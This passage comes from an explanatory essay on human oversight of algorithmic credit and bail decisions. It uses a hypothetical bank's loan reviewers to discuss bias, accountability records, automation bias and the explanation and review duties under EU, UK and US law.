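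The nationality results also show how one kind of complaint can arise without the other. German and Italian participants tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. If a bank had equal numbers of German and Italian reviewers, with equally strong preferences, and assigned files at random, the two groups of applicants could have identical approval rates, but each applicant's chances would still depend on the reviewer's nationality.

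Evidence from courts covers real decisions, but it tests risk scores and recommendations rather than feature-importance charts. Kentucky judges setting bail already had access to each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money from defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared cases before and after the change and on either side of the cut-off. The recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges worried less about mistakes when they could partly blame the recommendation.

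A cut-off like this can conflict with individual fairness even if every judge follows it. Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 and counted 6 to 13 as moderate risk (Minneapolis Fed, *Who decides?*), so a defendant who scored 13 got the lenient recommendation and a nearly identical one who scored 14 did not. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations, and that the recommendations had little or no effect on how many people the states locked up. The second finding doesn't contradict Albright, because bail without money doesn't guarantee release. *Triage Score* (2026), on a similar tool in Utah, points out that a defendant may stay in jail for breaking the terms of release on another charge.

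In a randomised trial, a judge received risk scores for some arrested people but not for others. Preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) showed that the scores had little effect on decisions overall and no substantial effect on racial differences. But they may have made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men the tool rated as risky, widening an existing gap between the sexes. Because the trial involved only one judge, inconsistency between reviewers can't explain that gap. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider research and finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

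### Should reviewers see protected traits?

The simplest argument for hiding gender or nationality is that reviewers can't act on what they don't know. The professionals in the Commission's experiment saw both and had preferences about both. US law also bars lenders from considering gender in loan decisions, so a reviewer who sees it has little legitimate use for it.

However, hiding a trait from reviewers leaves its proxies visible but harder to recognise. One participant in Goyal and colleagues' study had just learned that the model might discriminate. They thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but didn't know how to tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. A reviewer who knew that the model was biased against women and that the applicant was a woman could at least have looked at the file again.

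Ignoring a trait can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose that half the applicants with short histories are men and half are women, and that 44% of the men and 30% of the women default. A model without access to gender predicts a 37% risk for all of them, which is above the bank's 35% cut-off, so everyone is ruled out. A model that used gender would recommend approving the women, and the men would be no worse off. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several real cases in which including a sensitive feature left women or Black people better off. They also cite evidence that people may change their minds about such features when they learn this. Even so, a man who would have repaid may reasonably object that the bank refused him because of how other men behave.

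These arguments are mostly about what information the model or the bank should have, and neither requires Asha to see an applicant's gender while she decides. The bank could leave gender out of reviewers' files and let a separate team use it to compare approvals, overrides and repayments by group. That team could warn reviewers about proxies it finds, ideally with instructions on what to do, since warnings alone made people more aware without making their decisions fairer. But names and documents will often reveal an applicant's gender, and none of these experiments tested whether hiding it from reviewers makes lending fairer.

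### Does discretion correct unfairness or add to it?

Reviewers sometimes know things that make a refusal unfair. In a lending case study by HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, an applicant's income dips because they are receiving parental benefits. An analyst can see that the income will recover, but an automated system may register only the drop. In the child-welfare study, too, call workers used other information to correct some faulty scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) reports that a judge classified cases for cash bail more accurately than either a risk score or a large language model would have alone, and that adding the score's recommendations did not improve the judge's accuracy.

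In the loan experiment, people working with the model also made fairer decisions than the model alone, with or without a chart. This doesn't show that anybody recognised the bias, because reversing some recommendations at random would also narrow the gap between men and women. The model favoured 60% of men and 40% of women. If people had reversed one recommendation in five at random, the approval rates would have become 56% and 44%, and the ratio would have risen from 0.67 to 0.79. An explanation can therefore widen the gap just by making people follow a biased model more consistently. That can't fully explain the charts' effect, because approvals fell for women without clearly rising for men.

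The case against discretion is that reviewers may use it unevenly. The imaginary bank's recommendations were equal across groups, but after review one group had 30 more refusals. In experiments by Green and Chen, reported in Government Technology, risk scores changed how participants weighed a defendant's risk against other concerns and widened racial disparities, apparently without the participants noticing. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

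A human reviewer may not reassure applicants much either. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 267 people considered a loan scenario. Explanations and the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer to them, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did.

Removing reviewers' discretion would prevent justified overrides as well as uneven ones. It would also remove differences in perspective that can be useful. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) argues that people from different backgrounds may question different assumptions. It seems more promising for the bank to allow overrides only when reviewers can point to something the model didn't have, such as the foreign bank's letter, and then check whether applicants in every group have the same chance to supply it. Reviewers could still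 use such evidence unevenly, so the bank would need to record overrides by reviewer and by group, and assign files at random so that strict reviewers don't all serve the same neighbourhood.

With 200 recommended refusals in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between overturn rates of 30% and 15%. Finding out whether the chart contributes to that gap is much harder. If the bank showed the chart for half of those files, it could reliably detect a change in the gap only if the change were at least about 23 percentage points, even if every decision were independent. With ten times as many files, it could detect a change of about 7 points.

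## Accountability when similar cases end differently

Dina and Emil each ask the bank for £8,000 in the same month. Both moved to the country three years ago, use 90% of their available credit, and enclose a letter from a foreign bank confirming that they repaid two loans there. Asha refuses Dina, and Ben approves Emil. Dina happens to know Emil, so she complains and asks the bank to explain the difference.

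### Tracing the difference

The bank can compare the two files step by step, from the model's input data to what each reviewer thought.

| Step | What might differ | Record the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A balance from another day, a typing error, zeros in place of missing records | The values the model received, with their source and date |
| Model version | A retrained model or a new cut-off | The version, the score, the cut-off and a copy of the model that still runs |
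| Displayed explanation | The method, the baseline or the random draws | The chart as the reviewer saw it, plus its numbers, settings and software version |
| Guidance | A new memo or training session | The policy in force that day and the reviewer's training dates |
| Outside information | A letter or a phone call | The documents the reviewer opened and a note of each call |
| Reviewer's reasoning | The weight given to the same facts | A decision and a reason from before the reviewer saw the model's output, and again from after |

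Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call a record of this kind "decision–action lineage".

Suppose the bank kept all of it. The inputs match, and the same version of the model gave both applicants 38%. But between the two applications, the bank changed the chart's baseline from typical customers to people with short credit histories. Asha saw bars of 12 points for utilisation and 6 for length of history, while Ben saw 14 points for utilisation and nothing for history. Both reviewers had the same guidance, which let them consider "reliable evidence" of repayment abroad but didn't say what counts as reliable. Ben phoned the foreign bank, which confirmed Emil's letter. Asha didn't phone, and wrote that she couldn't verify Dina's letter.

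The bank now has a list of differences but doesn't know which of them mattered. It can rerun the model and the explanation program with one setting changed, but it can't repeat Asha's review in the same way. The closest it can come is to swap the reviewers' files, with the names changed and the original charts and notes attached, and ask each reviewer to decide without phoning anyone.

| Ben on Dina's file | Asha on Emil's file | Most likely source of the difference |
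|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Approves | The files, perhaps because only one letter was confirmed |
| Approves | Refuses | The reviewers |
| Approves | Approves | Both: Asha needs a confirmed letter and Ben doesn't |
| Refuses | Refuses | Both: a confirmed letter persuades Ben but not Asha |

Emil's file differs from Dina's in both the chart and the phone call, so a third version with Ben's chart but no call would help separate their effects. Single decisions also vary from day to day, and with only two files to test, the bank could send them to ten colleagues. If eight of the ten refused both, the problem would seem to be Emil's good luck rather than Dina's bad luck.

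### The model's reasons and the reviewer's reasons

Asha refused Dina's application because the model's prediction of 38% was above the cut-off and because she couldn't verify the foreign letter. If the bank told Dina this, she would learn that a phone call to her old bank might be enough. The easiest way to answer her, though, is to copy the chart into a letter and say that the bank refused her because of high credit utilisation and a short credit history. Those factors explain the model's prediction, not Asha's decision, and Dina would conclude from them that she should pay down her cards or wait a few years.

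Every bar on Ben's chart counted against Emil, so none of them can be Ben's reason for approving the loan.

A reviewer's written reason isn't a perfect record either. In the alert study by Weerts and colleagues, the charts changed the reasons people gave without clearly affecting how often their decisions were right. A reason Asha writes after seeing the chart may therefore come from the chart even if her decision didn't. A reason she writes six months later, in response to a complaint, is even less reliable. If she recorded a short reason before seeing the chart, the bank could compare it with her final one.

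Only a saved copy of the chart shows what Asha saw. Suppose the bank doesn't store charts because it can recompute them, and it recomputes this one when Dina appeals. The program now uses the new baseline and produces a chart with no bar for length of history. Asha's note mentions a short history, so the appeal panel concludes that she made up a reason or misread the screen, when she had copied down exactly what was there. Even without a deliberate change, a rerun may not reproduce the original explanation, though it is useful for checking whether the program worked properly.

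Detailed records have drawbacks. They hold more personal data, and reviewers who know a lawyer may read every note could start writing the safest reason instead of the real one. A drop-down menu with options such as "insufficient credit history" would make this worse, because it would list the model's terms and have no option for letters.

### Who can answer for what

People can reasonably answer for what they control and could have known about.

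| Who | What they control | Questions they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, features, testing, explanation software | Why does a short history raise the predicted risk? Does the model work for recent migrants? |
| Bank | Choice of model, cut-off, chart settings, time per file, records | Why 35%? Why did the baseline change? Why is there no rule about foreign letters? |
| Supervisor | Training, workloads, checks on decisions | Did reviewers know they could phone a foreign bank? Had anybody noticed that they were split on these letters? |
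| Reviewer | Reading the file, making enquiries, deciding, giving a reason | Why did the letter count for so little? |

Who has to answer for what depends on who built each part of the system. A bank that built its own model also has to answer the questions that would otherwise go to the developer. If the bank bought the model and a contractor built the reviewers' screen, the contractor may be the only one who knows how the chart works. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review 122 studies on accountability for applications built on language models. They therefore treat the firms that supply a model separately from those that integrate, deploy and oversee it. They found that writers often call for human oversight without saying who should review, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system.

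Asha can explain why she refused Dina, but neither she nor Ben can explain why Dina and Emil got different answers, because each saw only one of the two files. Neither reviewer broke a rule, since the guidance didn't define "reliable". Only someone who sees many files can notice that reviewers disagree about foreign letters, and only someone with authority over policy can fix it. The bank is therefore accountable for the difference between the two decisions, even though each decision has a reviewer's name on it.

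### When the nearest person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person nearest to the system protects the system instead of the person.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made things much worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. The newspapers still led with human error. Elish accepts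 that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the blame stopped with them.

Her account of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, comes closer to the bank's situation. Certification rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. Research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly, but certification doesn't cover the handover. When the autopilot and the pilots fail together, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly, so the failure is attributed to the pilots alone. A bank creates the same problem if it tests its model's accuracy but never tests how reviewers use the model. If a decision goes wrong, the bank has a validation report for the model but nothing similar for Asha's use of it.

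Reviewers in lending would also tend to be blamed more for bad approvals than for bad refusals. If Ben approves someone against the model's advice and that person defaults, the file shows that he overrode the model, but nobody finds out if Asha refuses someone who would have repaid. A reviewer who worries about blame therefore has reason to follow the model when it advises refusal, whatever the letter says. Albright offered a similar explanation for the Kentucky judges, who became more lenient once they could put part of the blame on a recommendation.

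Elish doesn't claim that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer and its software. The technicians couldn't have known that the machine was malfunctioning, and the press reported the overdoses only after months of investigation. Elish expects misplaced blame mainly right after a highly publicised accident. Credit refusals rarely make headlines, and a pattern of unfair ones tends to emerge slowly, so outsiders may well blame the bank. Asha faces a greater risk of blame inside the bank, where managers look at individual files. Elish studied how people in the United States perceive blame, but not legal liability.

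### Rules that require a human

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Second, the policies are written as if people can, which makes it acceptable to use faulty algorithms without fixing them. An agency can tell the public that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that person.

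The experiments in earlier sections mostly support the first claim, but the call workers in Allegheny County, who had information besides the score, caught many of its errors. Whether people can oversee a model seems to depend on what other information they have.

Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and approve or reject it. A private bank has no electorate, but its regulator could ask for the same evidence. Before naming the loan reviewers as its safeguard, the bank would have to test whether they catch the model's mistakes.

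None of this implies that the bank should remove the reviewers. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from previous cases. A credit model only generalises from previous cases. It can't take Dina's letter into account because no letter was among its inputs. Two applicants with identical features may also have very different circumstances. One might have a short credit history because she moved country, and the other because he spent years avoiding his creditors.

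Individual justice is hard to reconcile with Dina's complaint, however. If Asha should judge Dina's file purely on its own merits, Ben's approval of Emil is irrelevant. Dina would hardly accept that, and her objection is reasonable, because nothing in the merits of the two cases explains the different outcomes. The bank could respect both individual justice and consistency by letting reviewers depart from the model for reasons that it then applies to everyone. Ben's phone call was a good idea, so the bank could make such calls standard for all foreign letters and reopen Dina's file. Reviewers would still be free to notice other gaps in the guidance.

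### Giving the AI responsibility

Reviewers may check a decision less carefully if they feel it is partly the model's. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this effect with feature-importance charts in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). In their online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers also showed a SHAP chart to 102 of them, chosen at random. The model was 98% accurate until the researchers altered its inputs to make it right only half the time. Participants received no feedback on their performance.

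The researchers counted how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a harmful change) or from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (a helpful change). On average, people made 1.0 harmful changes and 0.6 helpful ones over the twelve cars, so the advice left them slightly worse off. Afterwards they filled in a survey about how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible its contribution was for the outcome.

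In the paper's statistical model, people who found the AI more transparent gave it more of the responsibility (0.664), and people who gave it more responsibility made more harmful changes (0.327). Multiplying these coefficients gives 0.217. The route through trust in the AI's competence added 0.211. Apart from these two routes, perceived transparency was associated with fewer harmful changes (−0.255). Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful changes (0.217 + 0.211 − 0.255 = 0.173). None of the corresponding routes to helpful changes was statistically significant.

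This fits the worry about reviewers handing responsibility to the model, but the chart itself contributed little. The chart was the only factor the researchers assigned at random. It modestly raised perceived transparency, and its correlation with responsibility was just 0.100. The results in each group can be roughly estimated from the paper's other correlations.

| Average per person, over twelve cars | No chart | Chart |
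|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Helpful changes | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance with 200 people. The rest of the chain links one survey answer to another, or to behaviour that came before the survey. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times could truthfully say afterwards that the outcome was partly the AI's doing. In that case, following the AI would explain the answer about responsibility, rather than the reverse. Matschak and colleagues tested some alternative models, but the ones they report changed the relationship between trust and responsibility, not the one between responsibility and following the AI. The participants also didn't have to answer for their mistakes, whereas Asha does.

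The suggested safeguards include reminding people that the final decision is theirs, having them record a judgment before they see the explanation, and asking them to explain why if they change their mind to agree with the AI. The experiment didn't test any of these. The last two would at least improve the bank's records, even if they didn't improve its decisions.

### What the law asks for

The main European, British and American rules on automated decisions that bear on a case like Dina's all require some form of explanation for the person affected, and several also require a reviewer who is competent to decide. None of them requires two reviewers to reach the same decision on the same file.

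| Law | Explanation | Competent reviewer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, for solely automated decisions | A right to human intervention in most such decisions | Applies since 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for decisions based on high-risk systems | Yes | Oversight duties for credit scoring start on 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Information about solely automated decisions | A right to human intervention in such decisions | In force since February 2026 |
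| California privacy regulations | Yes, on request | Needed if a business wants to fall outside the rules | Compliance due by 1 January 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, specific reasons for a refusal | No | In force |

#### The GDPR and two court judgments

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, a bank whose reviewers decide every case is outside Article 22 only if those reviewers have the authority and competence to change the decision and their involvement is more than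 a token gesture.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made accountability for automated decisions harder to avoid. A lender had refused credit to someone scored by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment was about an outside agency's score, but the same reasoning might apply to a bank whose own reviewers accept nearly every refusal its model recommends.

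The bank could make Asha and Ben consistent by pressing them both to follow the model, but the more closely they followed it, the weaker the bank's claim that a human makes the decision would be. An override rate that one manager sees as noise may be the lawyers' best evidence of real review, though a high rate wouldn't prove that the reviewers made good decisions.

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation has to contain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that a person in this position can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data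 would have changed the result. If the firm claims trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on each side.

A feature-importance chart can't provide the kind of example the Court gave. The same bars are compatible with either a lower or a higher risk at 50% utilisation, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B, so the bank would have to rerun the model with the changed figure to tell Dina which it would be.

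In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that the contract exception could apply even where a human could have made the decision.

#### The AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute over a five-year loan.

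Article 86 gives people affected by such a decision a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that aren't solely automated. For Dina, an explanation of the system's role would include the 38% and perhaps the chart. The main elements would presumably include Asha's view that she couldn't verify the letter, so a copy of the chart alone would be an incomplete explanation.

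The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of these duties. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 14 and 26, will apply to credit scoring and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the old date of 2 August 2026. A system already in use before the new date is subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps its old model unchanged could remain exempt for years.

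Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose general starting date was 2 August 2026. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so it is doubtful whether Dina could rely on it before December 2027.

#### The UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Firms may make such decisions more freely than before, though the limits are tighter when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, have a human intervene and contest the outcome. These safeguards don't apply to Asha's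 decision to refuse Dina if Asha really weighed Dina's letter, but they probably do if she clicked through the model's recommendation in five seconds.

California's privacy regulations are more specific about what a reviewer has to do. They apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. So Asha would have to understand the chart, not just have it on her screen. Where the rules apply, people can ask about the logic of the system and how the business used its output. The rules cover lending in principle, but California's privacy act exempts much of the data that banks already handle under federal financial privacy law. A separate California law from September 2026 deals with employee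 dismissals, not lending.

#### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The official commentary on the rule covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgment. If the lender refuses an applicant on the score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the score. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a person then refuses them, the reasons must come from that person's assessment. If the score doesn't settle the application and a person refuses it after further review, the reasons must come from both. Dina's case looks most like the third, because the bank's model only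 proposes a refusal. An American lender in the bank's position would have to tell her about the unverified letter as well as her card balance.

The commentary also lets a lender choose its reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or just above the pass mark or with all applicants. These comparisons can rank different factors highest, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully give Dina different reasons. Lenders must generally keep the application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling a consumer of the decision. That would seem to include a chart the reviewer relied on.

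#### Why a right to reasons doesn't reveal inconsistency

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in their accuracy and robustness, but this duty applies to the system, and the model gave Dina and Emil the same score. Under discrimination law, the difference between their cases could become part of Dina's evidence if she could show that the bank tends to refuse women and approve men with similar files. A mere disagreement between two reviewers, with no pattern by sex or another protected trait, would not help her.

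Dina was also unusually lucky to know Emil. Her rights to an explanation cover her own decision, and privacy law would stop the bank from showing her someone else's file. An applicant could receive a complete and honest account of Asha's reasons, find them sensible, and never learn that another reviewer would have approved the application. Only the bank has both files, so nobody will have to answer for the difference unless the bank compares them or a regulator makes it do so.
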